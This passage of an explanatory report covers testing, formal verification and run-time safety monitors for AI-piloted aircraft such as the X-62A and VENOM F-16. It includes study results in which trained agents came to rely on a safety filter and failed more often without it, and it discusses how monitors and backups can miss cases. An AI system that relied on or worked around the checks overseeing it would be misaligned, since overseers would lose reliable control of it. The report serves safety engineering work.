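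According to DARPA (2026), the conversion leaves the jet's core software unchanged and adds equipment that lets an agent operate the flight controls and sensors. MilitarySpot describes an automatic throttle that also lets the agent set the engine's thrust. A human pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control. Air Force Research Laboratory's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026) describes one mission with a single test pilot aboard, whereas the X-62A usually carries two people.

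DARPA announced that an AI agent had controlled a VENOM F-16, but didn't identify the agent, explain how it was trained or describe the maneuvers it flew. The flights are therefore better evidence that the added equipment works than that a particular learned policy transfers well to a second type of test aircraft.

### Whether any of them flew something new

A learned policy can fly a real jet without doing anything a pilot would find unusual. Public accounts of the ACE and HAVE REMY flights are good evidence that learned policies controlled the X-62A, because the accounts come from government participants as well as companies. No public report documents a maneuver that was new to human pilots.

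Colonel James Valpiani, who then commanded the Test Pilot School, told reporters that the team had seen "some behaviors that are different than what we expect to see" in the ACE flights, according to Defense One, but he gave no example. He also said that trust in the program meant complying with the norms that human pilots follow, so the testers had reason to correct the most unusual behavior. Shield AI's agent, for instance, flew more in the way pilots had advised after engineers changed its training.

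The best public evidence comes from HAVE REMY. Wu, a fighter pilot, said the agents mostly flew expected evasions, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving. At times they did things that fighter pilots "don't necessarily recognize as a traditional missile evasion technique". Wang recalled an agent that turned left by banking right and pushing, instead of banking left and pulling the nose up toward the turn. The crew floated out of their seats as the jet made a wide outside turn, then nosed over into a dive.

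Lift acts roughly at right angles to the wings, and pushing the nose down hard enough reverses it. An aircraft that banks 60 degrees to the right and pushes therefore accelerates down and to the left. It could get the same force by rolling 120 degrees to the left and pulling, but that takes twice as much roll. People tolerate pulling much better than pushing, so pilots have a good reason to choose the longer roll. Training doesn't give a policy that preference unless its reward or limits discourage pushing. Nobody has published whether the shorter roll explains what this agent did.

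Probably nobody programmed this flight, since the developers describe the agents as trained rather than scripted. The evidence that it was new to pilots is weaker, because they already have names for an outside turn and for the nose-over, which they call a bunt. The crew was surprised to see an agent use the two together to evade a missile. Wang and Wu are well placed to judge that, but they were speaking from memory in an interview. The Air Force has not released the flight data or compared the flight with a record of human evasions.

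Wang also didn't say whether the maneuver worked. The missile was simulated in flight as well as in training, so a maneuver that exploited an error in the missile's programmed behavior could succeed on a real aircraft without being useful against a real missile. Swift's split-S differs less from human flying but is better documented, because researchers recorded the paths of the drone and the human pilots through the same gates.

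## Testing and proof before flight

Nobody could have written a test for the outside turn that surprised the HAVE REMY crew, because nobody knew the agent would fly it. A learned controller can produce far more action sequences than anyone could list, so designers specify properties that every sequence must have, such as staying above the ground, within load limits and clear of other aircraft. An unfamiliar maneuver is acceptable if it has these properties.

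### Writing a property down

A formal property names the states a flight may start from, the period it covers and the condition that must hold. For example:

for every start with *h*(0) ≥ 1,000 m, and every time *t* from 0 to 300 s: *h*(*t*) ≥ 300 m

Here *h* is height. A load limit has the same form, with a condition such as −3 ≤ *n*(*t*) ≤ 9, where *n* is the load factor. For separation, *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The property therefore requires the aircraft to be at least 500 feet apart horizontally *or* at least 100 feet apart vertically at every moment. If the designer wrote "and" instead, the property would forbid one aircraft from passing 1,000 feet directly above another.

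Some properties require the aircraft to achieve something, because otherwise a controller could satisfy every safety property by never taking off. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly exercise in checking neural-network controllers. In one problem, a four-rotor drone has five seconds to settle at a height between 0.94 and 1.06 meters.

A property covers only what its author thought of. If *h* means height above sea level, an aircraft can satisfy the first property and still hit a hill.

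### What clean test flights show

The simplest check is to fly the policy many times in simulation and count violations. If it fails in a fraction *p* of flights, the chance that *n* independent flights are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After *n* clean flights, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. For 10,000 clean flights, the limit is 3 in 10,000. If one of the 10,000 flights fails, the limit rises to about 4.7 in 10,000.

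Engineers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours in airliner systems. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or 342,000 years of continuous flight. A cluster running 10,000 simulations at once, each at 100 times real speed, could cover those hours in 125 days, but an error in the simulator would affect all of them.

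The flights also have to be independent. A frozen policy repeats the same flight if it starts from the same state with the same random numbers, so 10,000 repeats provide no more evidence than one flight.

Even three billion clean hours would cover only the kinds of flight that the testers sampled. Suppose a sensor fault occurs in 1% of real flights but never in the tests, and the policy fails in half of those flights. Its real failure rate is 50 in 10,000, about 17 times the limit that 10,000 clean tests seemed to establish. *DeepSafe* (2017), a paper on checking neural networks, notes that developers train and test networks on finite sets of examples and then expect them to do well on new ones. Public research on air combat can't easily close the gap between tests and real flights because the performance of military radars is usually secret, as Pierron and Lahire point out.

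Gaps in test coverage are more likely when a policy flies in unusual ways, because its own commands help determine which states it reaches. If no test opponent provokes it into a slow, steep reversal, the tests won't show how that reversal ends.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Random test flights seldom reveal rare failures, so testers can train a second agent to look for them. Lee and colleagues did this with prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when aircraft are about to come too close. The second agent controlled the parts of the simulation normally left to chance, mainly the pilots' own changes of speed, heading and climb rate.

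At each step, the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability of what it made happen. At the end, it gets a bonus if there was a near mid-air collision and otherwise loses more points the farther apart the aircraft stayed. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so more likely failures score higher. For example, a collision that takes three pilot actions, each with a probability of 1 in 10, scores −6.9 before the bonus, while one that takes a single action with a probability of 1 in 100,000 scores −11.5. Without the probability term, the search would return mostly useless results, because a pilot who swerves at the last moment can defeat almost any avoidance system.

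The agent picks seeds, the starting numbers for the simulator's random number generator, instead of setting the pilots' actions directly. It keeps the seeds that lead toward a failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the simulator, with its models of sensors, aircraft and pilots, was too complicated to control piece by piece. Because the agent doesn't use any information about the internal workings of the system under test, the same method can test a neural network.

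The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, ordinary random sampling found none in the same computing time.

These are not failure rates, because the encounters began in positions likely to lead to a conflict and the agent then chose the pilots' actions to cause one. Random sampling is the right way to estimate the failure rate. Lee and colleagues cite 75 million simulated encounters in which the probability of a near mid-air collision was 3.6 in 10,000 with ACAS X and 4.4 in 10,000 with TCAS, the older system it was designed to replace.

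The search also records in full how each failure happened. In one encounter, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a simulated pilot took to respond to an instruction to climb. The pilot then climbed from below the other aircraft instead of from above it. In another, three aircraft each received conflicting coordination messages from the other two, and the system told all three to follow the same climb rate, so they gained no vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this weakness and were working on it, which is good evidence that the search finds real problems.

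The search's estimates of how likely each failure is depend on the model of pilots' behavior. Some failures involved a sudden climb or dive toward a passing aircraft. Lee and colleagues think these are even rarer than their model predicts, because the simulator left out the early traffic alerts that warn real pilots. The search found no near mid-air collision in 82 of the two-aircraft encounters, and they could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one.

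### Proof about one decision

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a range, including inputs that no one has tested. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype uses 45 neural networks, each with 300 units in six layers. Each network receives five numbers that describe the positions and motion of the two aircraft, and scores five possible turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. A designer might want to prove that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching.

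Each unit in these networks is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, *x*), so it passes a positive input through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If we knew which units were doing which, the network would reduce to linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard technique, could check the property. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of these two states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the limit on the straightforward approach of checking every combination.

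*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program that avoids most of these combinations. The program extends the simplex method by letting a unit's input and output mismatch temporarily, then correcting the mismatches, according to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026). It considers a unit's two cases separately only when it has to. Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could. *DeepSafe* calls it sound and complete, meaning its proofs are correct and it will always reach an answer given enough time. In practice, the original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

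Newer tools quickly calculate limits on a network's output and split the problem when those limits are too loose. Suppose a tiny network computes max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*) for inputs between −1 and 1, and designers want to prove that its output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit can reach 1, so the tool first calculates a limit of 2, which is too loose to prove this. The tool then splits the input range at zero. In each half, one of the units always gives zero, so the output can't exceed 1 and the property holds. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools have converged on this approach and run it on graphics processors.

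The following year's report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), allows 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu question. The ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 parameters each, are now among the smaller entries. The largest is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Lockheed Martin's low-level air combat policies have 12,288 hidden units and would have only about 1.3 million parameters even with 100 inputs.

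A network's size is a poor guide to whether a tool can prove something about it, though. Some questions about the large image classifier involve changing only a single pixel, while a flight controller has to be safe over a wide range of speeds, heights and angles. The competition also includes control problems that require a proof over the whole permitted range of states, for networks with only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. On a set of six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question, one of the strongest tools failed to answer 5% of 60,000 questions, and 14% of those about one of the networks.

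Many proof tools also assume exact arithmetic, but an aircraft's computer rounds its numbers. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Lockheed Martin's team had seen the same effect when tiny differences between graphics processors changed who won a simulated dogfight. A proof is therefore more convincing if the tool accounts for rounding and the property holds with some margin.

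Verification tools can be wrong. In 2025, three of the seven gave incorrect answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample, though the one with by far the most errors doesn't claim that its proofs are sound. The organizers include problems with known answers to catch such faults. These checks matter more as tools become quicker to write. Two researchers built the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

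### Proof about a whole flight

Whether a left turn avoids a collision depends on how the aircraft responds, what the other aircraft does and what the network advises a second later. Proving that the network advises the turn therefore doesn't prove that the turn will prevent a collision.

Reachability analysis checks the whole flight. It starts from a set of states, such as every height between 1,000 and 1,100 meters combined with every speed between 150 and 160 meters per second. The program calculates a set containing every command the controller could give from those states, then a set containing every state the aircraft could reach next. It repeats these two steps until the end of the flight. If none of the sets of states contains a forbidden state, every flight from the starting set is safe, at least in the model.

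The exact sets usually have complicated shapes, so the program encloses them in simpler, slightly larger ones. The excess carries over into the next step and can grow. Suppose a controller halves an error at every step by commanding a correction of −0.5 times the error. An error between −1 and 1 then shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5. But a crude program might record only the two ranges, −1 to 1 for the error and −0.5 to 0.5 for the correction, and add them to get −1.5 to 1.5. The calculated range then grows by half at each step. After ten steps, it would include errors of up to 58, when the largest possible is about 0.001. Better programs keep track of how each command depends on the state, which reduces this growth but doesn't eliminate it.

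The controllers in the exercise that Sasaki and colleagues describe are therefore small, with at most 1,000 units and five hidden layers. In one problem, a drone with 12 state variables must settle at a set height, making 50 decisions over five seconds. One tool, CORA, took 33 seconds to prove that it would. CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 1,024 groups and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove it only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions. An AlphaDogfight engagement could involve 15,000 decisions, and a proof would also have to allow for everything the opponent might do.

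Neither of the two verification tools used on a spacecraft-docking controller trained by reinforcement learning could prove that the spacecraft would stay within its speed limit for 40 seconds. The limit depends on the spacecraft's distance from the craft it is docking with. Simulated flights looked stable, but the set of possible states calculated by one of the tools, CORA, grew too large to prove anything.

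Designers can train a policy in ways that make it easier to verify. For a simulated robot that has to avoid an obstacle, researchers trained one network in the usual way and another on whole sets of nearby states. The verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to prove the first network safe and 2.3 seconds to prove the second safe.

A problem called VerticalCAS shows how much the result depends on things outside the network. Small networks advise a pilot descending toward another aircraft about 130 feet below. The two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. CORA and CROWN-Reach both analyzed two simplified pilots, one who always uses the middle permitted acceleration and one who always uses the worst.

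| Initial descent | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |

In the last row, no network could have kept the aircraft far enough apart. The hardest pull-up the model permits is a third of *g*, or 10.7 ft/s². Stopping a descent of 28.5 ft/s at that rate takes *v*²/2*a*, or about 38 feet, so an aircraft that starts 129 feet above the other comes within 91 feet whatever the advice. When a property fails, designers should therefore check whether the starting states include positions that no advice could make safe before they conclude that the policy is at fault. The proofs in the table also cover less than the original property, which was meant to hold for a pilot who varies the acceleration from one second to the next.

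Both kinds of proof apply to equations that an aircraft may not follow exactly. Lee and colleagues observe that formal methods often require simplifying the model or checking only part of the system. A simulation can include more realistic physics but covers only the flights somebody runs, so designers have reason to use both proof and simulation.

### What pilots can judge

Designers can turn a pilot's objection into a new property to verify. For example, test pilots suggested a closing-speed limit for Shield AI's agent, and software can check that limit on every later flight.

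People who know how aircraft operate can also judge whether a failure matters. Lee and colleagues sorted the near mid-air collisions by hand and concluded that several required maneuvers pilots almost never fly, such as a very tight turn by one aircraft while the other descended fast. Making ACAS X react earlier to such cases would also produce more unnecessary alerts, and pilots may come to ignore the system if these are frequent.

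People can watch only a small number of flights. If a pilot reviews 100 randomly chosen flights and finds nothing wrong, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%, even if the pilot never misses a fault. Reviewers can use their time better by watching flights that came close to a limit or had a high novelty score, though the 3/*n* rule that gives the 3% figure doesn't apply to flights chosen this way.

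A pilot who recognizes a maneuver during review may wrongly assume that the policy flies it for the reasons a pilot would. Suppose a policy always breaks away at a range of 900 meters because its training opponents always attacked from there. This looks like a well-timed defensive turn against those opponents, but it comes too late against one that attacks from 1,500 meters.

Some designs let reviewers examine more than the flight path. Pierron and Lahire describe KTAB, a method in which hand-written rules propose several maneuvers and a learned network chooses among them. A log of the proposals would show a pilot which maneuvers the network rejected, but not why.

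Engineers can test a proposed explanation by changing the situation. If pilots think a policy broke off an attack because it was running out of speed, engineers can replay the same moment with more speed and see whether it still breaks off. Some explanations are likely to be incomplete. Lee and colleagues found that near mid-air collisions rarely had a single cause. In the encounter where two aircraft crossed in height, the delay, the aircraft turning toward each other, and two earlier changes in one aircraft's climb rate all contributed.

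### Testing again after retraining

Retraining can change every weight in a network, so clean flights by the old version don't count toward *n* for the new one. Five versions with 10,000 clean flights each don't provide the same evidence as one version with 50,000. This is a problem for programs like the X-62A dogfight tests, where engineers retrained the agents daily.

Repeated testing also gives bad policies more chances to pass. A policy that fails in 3 of every 10,000 flights has a 5% chance of completing 10,000 flights without a failure. If engineers train 20 such policies and test each one this way, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 64%. They can guard against this by testing the selected policy again on new flights.

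Old failures are still worth replaying, because retraining may bring them back. But a fixed list can't reveal a new weakness, so Lee and colleagues adapted their search to compare a new system with an old one. It runs the same encounter with each system, using the same random seeds, and rewards the search agent when the new system fails and the old one doesn't.

They tried this on 2,700 two-aircraft encounters, keeping the ten highest-scoring flights from each. In 28 of the 27,000 flights, ACAS X had a near mid-air collision and TCAS did not. When they searched for the opposite result, they found 39 flights in which only TCAS failed. ACAS X was safer overall, but comparing only the totals would have hidden the cases where it alone failed. Some of these failures happened because ACAS X is designed to wait longer before it alerts, which avoids many unnecessary warnings but leaves less time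 when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

Designers also have to repeat any proof about a network after retraining it, which has become practical for small networks. The competition's ACAS Xu set has 186 questions, each with a limit of 116 seconds, so a full run takes at most six hours, though any question that times out is left unanswered.

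## Safety limits enforced during flight

Retraining a policy makes earlier tests and proofs of it out of date. Run-time assurance eases this problem by doing part of the checking during flight. A separate, simpler program checks each command before it reaches the aircraft and replaces any that could lead to a crash. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers don't have to verify the checker again each time they retrain the policy, because the checker doesn't depend on how the policy works. They add that designers still need some confidence in the policy itself.

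### Keeping a way out

It isn't enough to check that the aircraft is within its limits now. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. The checker therefore has to look ahead, and it does so in a cycle that repeats many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor uses a model of the aircraft to predict its state after one step of that command.
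3. From that predicted state, the monitor simulates a backup, which is a simple recovery such as leveling the wings and climbing.
4. If the simulated recovery breaks no limit and ends in a state the aircraft can hold, such as a level circle, the command goes through. Otherwise the backup takes over.

Every command that passes the check leaves the aircraft in a state with a known recovery. If the next command fails the check, the backup can fly that recovery. This keeps the aircraft safe for the whole flight, as long as it starts in a safe state and the model is accurate.

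This design comes from the Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verified backup and a module that switches between them. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about 20 years earlier. Phan, Grosu and colleagues write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that the backup in the traditional version keeps control permanently after taking over. The version in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) returns control to the unverified controller when the system is safe and stable again. If this happens too early, the two controllers may alternate rapidly at the edge of the safe region, which can wear out the machinery that moves the control surfaces.

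### How low a diving aircraft can go

Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 200 meters per second. Its backup takes one second to respond and roll the wings level, then pulls up at 5 g. Gravity cancels about 1 g of that, leaving about 4 g to bend the path upward.

The aircraft descends at 200 × sin 30° = 100 meters per second, so it loses 100 meters during the one-second delay. The pull-up follows an arc of radius *v*²/4*g*, or about 1,020 meters, and the aircraft loses the radius times (1 − cos 30°), or about 137 meters, along it. The backup must therefore act at least 237 meters above the ground, plus a margin.

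| Dive angle | Speed | Lost in the delay | Lost in the pull-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 200 m/s | 100 m | 137 m | 237 m |
| 30° | 300 m/s | 150 m | 307 m | 457 m |
| 60° | 200 m/s | 173 m | 510 m | 683 m |

If the monitor checks ten times a second, the aircraft in the first row drops 10 meters between checks. At 250 meters, another step of the dive would take it to 240, where it could still recover, so the monitor allows the command. At 240 meters, another step would take it to 230, which is too low to recover, so the backup takes over. The aircraft then clears the ground by only 3 meters, so designers add a margin.

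### The ground-collision system on the F-16

The best-known system of this kind is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which protects human pilots. It predicts the path the aircraft would take in a recovery and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path would come within a buffer distance of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

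The Air Force Research Laboratory finished testing it in 2010, after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If those recoveries were independent, the 3/*n* rule from the previous section puts the failure rate under those conditions below 0.18%, with 95% confidence.

Auto GCAS entered service in late 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported that the head of the company's Israeli division gave the same figures in December 2026, when she announced that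 Israel's F-16s would get the system. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy will also install it on two types of jet.

These rescues are strong evidence that an automatic backup can work in real emergencies. Counting them doesn't give a success rate, because the count leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. Human pilots rarely come close to the limit, whereas a learned policy might reach it many times in one flight.

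The designers ranked preventing collisions last among their priorities, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To find out what pilots would accept, a 1995 study had them dive toward the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery should start no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the 30-degree dive, the aircraft descends 150 meters in 1.5 seconds, so the recovery should start between 387 and 237 meters. A learned policy won't switch the system off after an unnecessary recovery, but an early takeover still interrupts its task.

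### Changing a command as little as possible

A Simplex switch gives the policy full control until the moment it gives it none. A control barrier function is gentler because it changes a command only as much as safety requires. The designer defines a margin *h*(*x*) that is zero at the edge of the safe region and positive inside it, where *x* is the state. If the aircraft's motion follows d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the command, then every command must satisfy

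∇*h*(*x*) · *f*(*x*) + ∇*h*(*x*) · *g*(*x*)*u* + α(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0

The symbol ∇*h* stands for how the margin changes with each part of the state. The first term is the rate at which the margin would change if the command were zero. The second is how much the command changes that rate. The last term, α(*h*), is the fastest loss of margin that the designer allows. It grows with the margin and is zero at the limit, so an aircraft far from a limit may approach it quickly, but one at the limit may not cross it. Software then finds the command that satisfies the inequality and is closest to the one the policy proposed, so a command that already satisfies it passes unchanged.

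For example, suppose a policy directly commands vertical speed *u* and the aircraft must stay above 300 meters. The margin *h* is the height minus 300, and the designer chooses α(*h*) = 0.5*h*. The inequality becomes *u* + 0.5*h* ≥ 0. If the policy commands a descent of 80 meters per second, the filter allows it at 500 meters, where the limit is 100. At 400 meters the filter reduces the descent to 50 meters per second, and at 320 meters to 10. With α(*h*) = 2*h*, the aircraft could descend at the full 80 until it was 40 meters above the floor, but would then have to slow much more abruptly.

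Real aircraft can't change their vertical speed instantly. A pull-up changes the acceleration, so if *h* is height alone, the second term is zero and the inequality doesn't restrict the command. A useful margin has to subtract the height a recovery would need, like the 237 meters in the dive. Hobbs and colleagues say the main difficulty is finding a large region in which some safe command always exists. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the theory, describes uses in cars and walking robots.

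The flights in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* were, as far as its authors know, the first to use this kind of control on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft, the X-62A. Their software mixes two commands instead of searching for the closest safe one:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−β*h*)

The setting β determines how close to a limit the backup starts to have an effect. The backup's share of control, λ, is 1 at the limit and almost 0 far inside it. The calculation is simpler because it doesn't need the gradient ∇*h*. In 14 tests, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on height, position and load. The aircraft stayed within the height limits but exceeded the load limits by a fraction of a g. The simplified model had predicted no overshoot, but the real aircraft's response lagged behind the command.

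### When the model is wrong

A monitor's reliability depends on the accuracy of its model. If damage or extra weight lets the diving aircraft pull only 4 g instead of 5, the net acceleration falls to 3 g and the aircraft needs 282 meters instead of 237. A monitor still using the 5 g figure would act 45 meters too late.

Designers can plan for a range of errors. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, studied how small errors in the equations of motion affect the guarantee. Hobbs and colleagues describe a stricter filter whose inequality must hold for every disturbance within a stated range, though a disturbance outside that range still voids the guarantee. Planning for the worst case also means that the monitor sometimes acts earlier than necessary. A monitor that allows for a 4 g pull-up must act at 282 meters every time,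 even when the aircraft could pull 5 g.

Faulty sensor data can make the backup dangerous. If the navigation system failed, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks the equipment it relies on and doesn't act if any has failed, which leaves the aircraft unprotected until the fault clears.

### Several aircraft and several limits

Suppose two aircraft approach each other head-on, and each aircraft's monitor is designed to assume that the other will fly straight. Each monitor calculates that its own aircraft could escape by climbing, so both let their aircraft continue. If both then climb, they collide higher up, because each escape was safe only if the other aircraft kept flying straight.

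One remedy is to check all the recoveries together. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, applied run-time checks to groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks. They proved that the checks prevent collisions even though the networks occasionally give unsafe commands. Their method also doesn't require proving in advance that the backup is safe, because a plan takes effect only after it passes a check. But joint checks require knowing every aircraft's plans, which cooperating aircraft can share. Because an opponent won't share its plans, a monitor has to allow for anything the opponent might do and keep its own aircraft farther away.

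Separate limits can conflict in a similar way. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area, a system with separate monitors may avoid the ground first and cross the boundary while pulling up. An integrated system could look for a maneuver that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to build. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combines the two limits in one filter, though only in simulation. The US Air Force's combined system for avoiding ground and midair collisions is close to entering service but not yet there, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop it.

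### What a limit forbids and what it misses

A tight limit can rule out a useful new maneuver. A policy that immediately begins a 7 g pull-up needs only about 91 meters to recover from the 30-degree dive, so it could safely continue down to 150 meters. The monitor would still intervene at 237 meters, because that height is calculated from the monitor's own backup maneuver rather than from what the policy would do next.

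The slow, steep reversal from the first section is harder to accommodate. Auto GCAS doesn't start a recovery when the angle of attack is too high or the speed too low, because the recovery might not work. Designers can forbid such reversals, accept that the aircraft has no protection during them, or allow them only where the aircraft has enough height to regain speed before recovering.

Designers can also enlarge the safe region by giving the monitor more escape maneuvers to choose from. For example, the automatic system for avoiding midair collisions considers nine maneuvers, so an aircraft that can't safely climb may still be able to turn. Auto GCAS also lets pilots select a smaller buffer for low flying, which gives less protection.

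Some rules cannot be written as geometric limits, whatever buffer or backup designers choose. Software can enforce the 500-foot separation in the Air Force's training rules because it is a distance. But whether another aircraft is a lawful target, or whether a mission justifies a risk, depends on identity, intent and purpose. A monitor could therefore approve every command in a flight that should never have taken place. D'Urso (2026) reports in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* that the tests of the VENOM F-16s keep a human "on the loop" to supervise the AI.

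### Whether agents come to depend on the filter

A filter can affect what a policy learns. Suppose a simulated spacecraft's policy commands full thrust toward a docking port, the filter brakes instead, and the spacecraft docks safely. The learning algorithm may credit the reward to full thrust, because that is what the policy commanded. Training then makes the unsafe command more likely.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to find out how often this happens. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. For each combination of task and training method, they trained ten agents that differed only in their random seeds, then tested each agent 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it. The table shows docking results for agents trained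 with PPO and a filter that simulates a backup. Some agents lost a little reward whenever the filter intervened.

| Task | Penalty in training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two dimensions, agents trained without the penalty came to depend heavily on the filter. The penalty reduced this dependence but didn't remove it. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty did equally well without the filter. The pendulum agents succeeded every time either way. Whether agents became dependent also varied with the random seed, so a designer can't infer dependence from the training method and has to test each finished policy with the filter off.

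Agents that trained without a filter, but lost reward for breaking a limit, were consistently among the best. This suggests that designers who train in simulation, where a crash harms nobody, may get better results by adding the filter after training. A filter during training is more valuable when agents learn on real hardware.

Depending on the filter may be acceptable if it always works. *Learning When to Act* (2026) deliberately trains policies to use a filter so that they can wait longer between commands. When the researchers removed the filter and its penalty, the average wait for a simulated four-rotor drone fell from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds, and the drone strayed further from its target state.

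If the policy comes to rely on the filter, the aircraft can lose its second layer of protection. Suppose a policy would break a limit in one flight in 1,000, and the filter fails independently in one flight in 1,000. The aircraft would then break the limit in one flight in a million. If the policy relies on the filter and would break the limit in half its flights, the aircraft would break it in one flight in 2,000.

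### Noticing unfamiliar situations

A ground-collision monitor may not trigger when the policy is in a situation its training didn't cover. Designers can add a second monitor to detect such situations. One approach is to measure the distance from the current state to the nearest states in the training record, much as the novelty score in the first section compares a new flight with earlier ones. This monitor wouldn't necessarily flag a maneuver that pilots have never seen, because a policy that learned the maneuver in training has already visited the states involved many times.

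But a familiar state can still be unsafe if the simulator was wrong about how the aircraft responds in it. Another kind of monitor therefore predicts the aircraft's next state and compares the prediction with sensor measurements. If the simulator predicts a roll rate of 60 degrees per second and the aircraft rolls at 45, conditions differ from those in training. The cause could be damage, weather or an error in the model.

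The alarm threshold is hard to choose. If errors in ordinary flight exceed it in 1% of checks, a monitor that checks ten times a second will raise a false alarm about every ten seconds. If the monitor waits for three large errors in a row, and the errors are independent, it will raise a false alarm about every 28 hours. In practice false alarms will be more frequent, because a gust that causes one large error usually lasts long enough to cause the next. Waiting also delays real alarms, which help only if the backup or a pilot can still recover the aircraft.

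During the HAVE REMY project, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School gave feedback on new monitoring algorithms from Lockheed Martin. The algorithms assess how closely an agent's flying on the real aircraft matches its performance in simulation. The company hasn't published how the algorithms work, how many real differences they caught or how often they raised false alarms.

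## Controllers that keep learning after release, and the rules on approving them

If a monitor detects that an aircraft no longer responds as its simulator predicted, a simple backup can bring the aircraft home. But a damaged aircraft may need a controller that adjusts to the damage to continue its task. Engineers have flown self-adjusting controllers since the 1960s, but these controllers differ greatly in what they adjust and in how hard they are to approve.

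### Three kinds of change in flight

Some controllers *tune* the numbers in a fixed formula. The roll controller described earlier corrects an error at a rate of *k* times its size, and tuning would change *k* in flight. The aircraft would then roll more or less sharply, but the controller would still only level the wings.

Other controllers *select* from a stored set of behaviors and revise their estimates of how well each one works during flight. They can produce new maneuvers by putting stored behaviors in an order nobody has tried. A controller could also *learn* a new policy by changing the weights of its network in the air. This can also produce new maneuvers, because it can create responses that the controller did not have at takeoff.

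If a controller tunes three numbers, each with ten possible settings, engineers can test all 1,000 combinations. If it instead makes ten selections in a row from 1,000 stored behaviors, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences, but engineers can still test each behavior separately. For a policy that learns in flight, they have no list of behaviors to test.

### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew so high that its control surfaces had almost no air to work against. Air at 100,000 feet is about 200 times as dense as at 230,000 feet, so at the same speed a given movement of the tail produces about 200 times the force. A controller therefore needs to make large corrections at the top of the flight and small ones lower down. The third X-15 had an adaptive system, the MH-96, that did this by tuning its gains, the numbers that play the role of *k*. It raised the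 gains until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then held the gains near that point.

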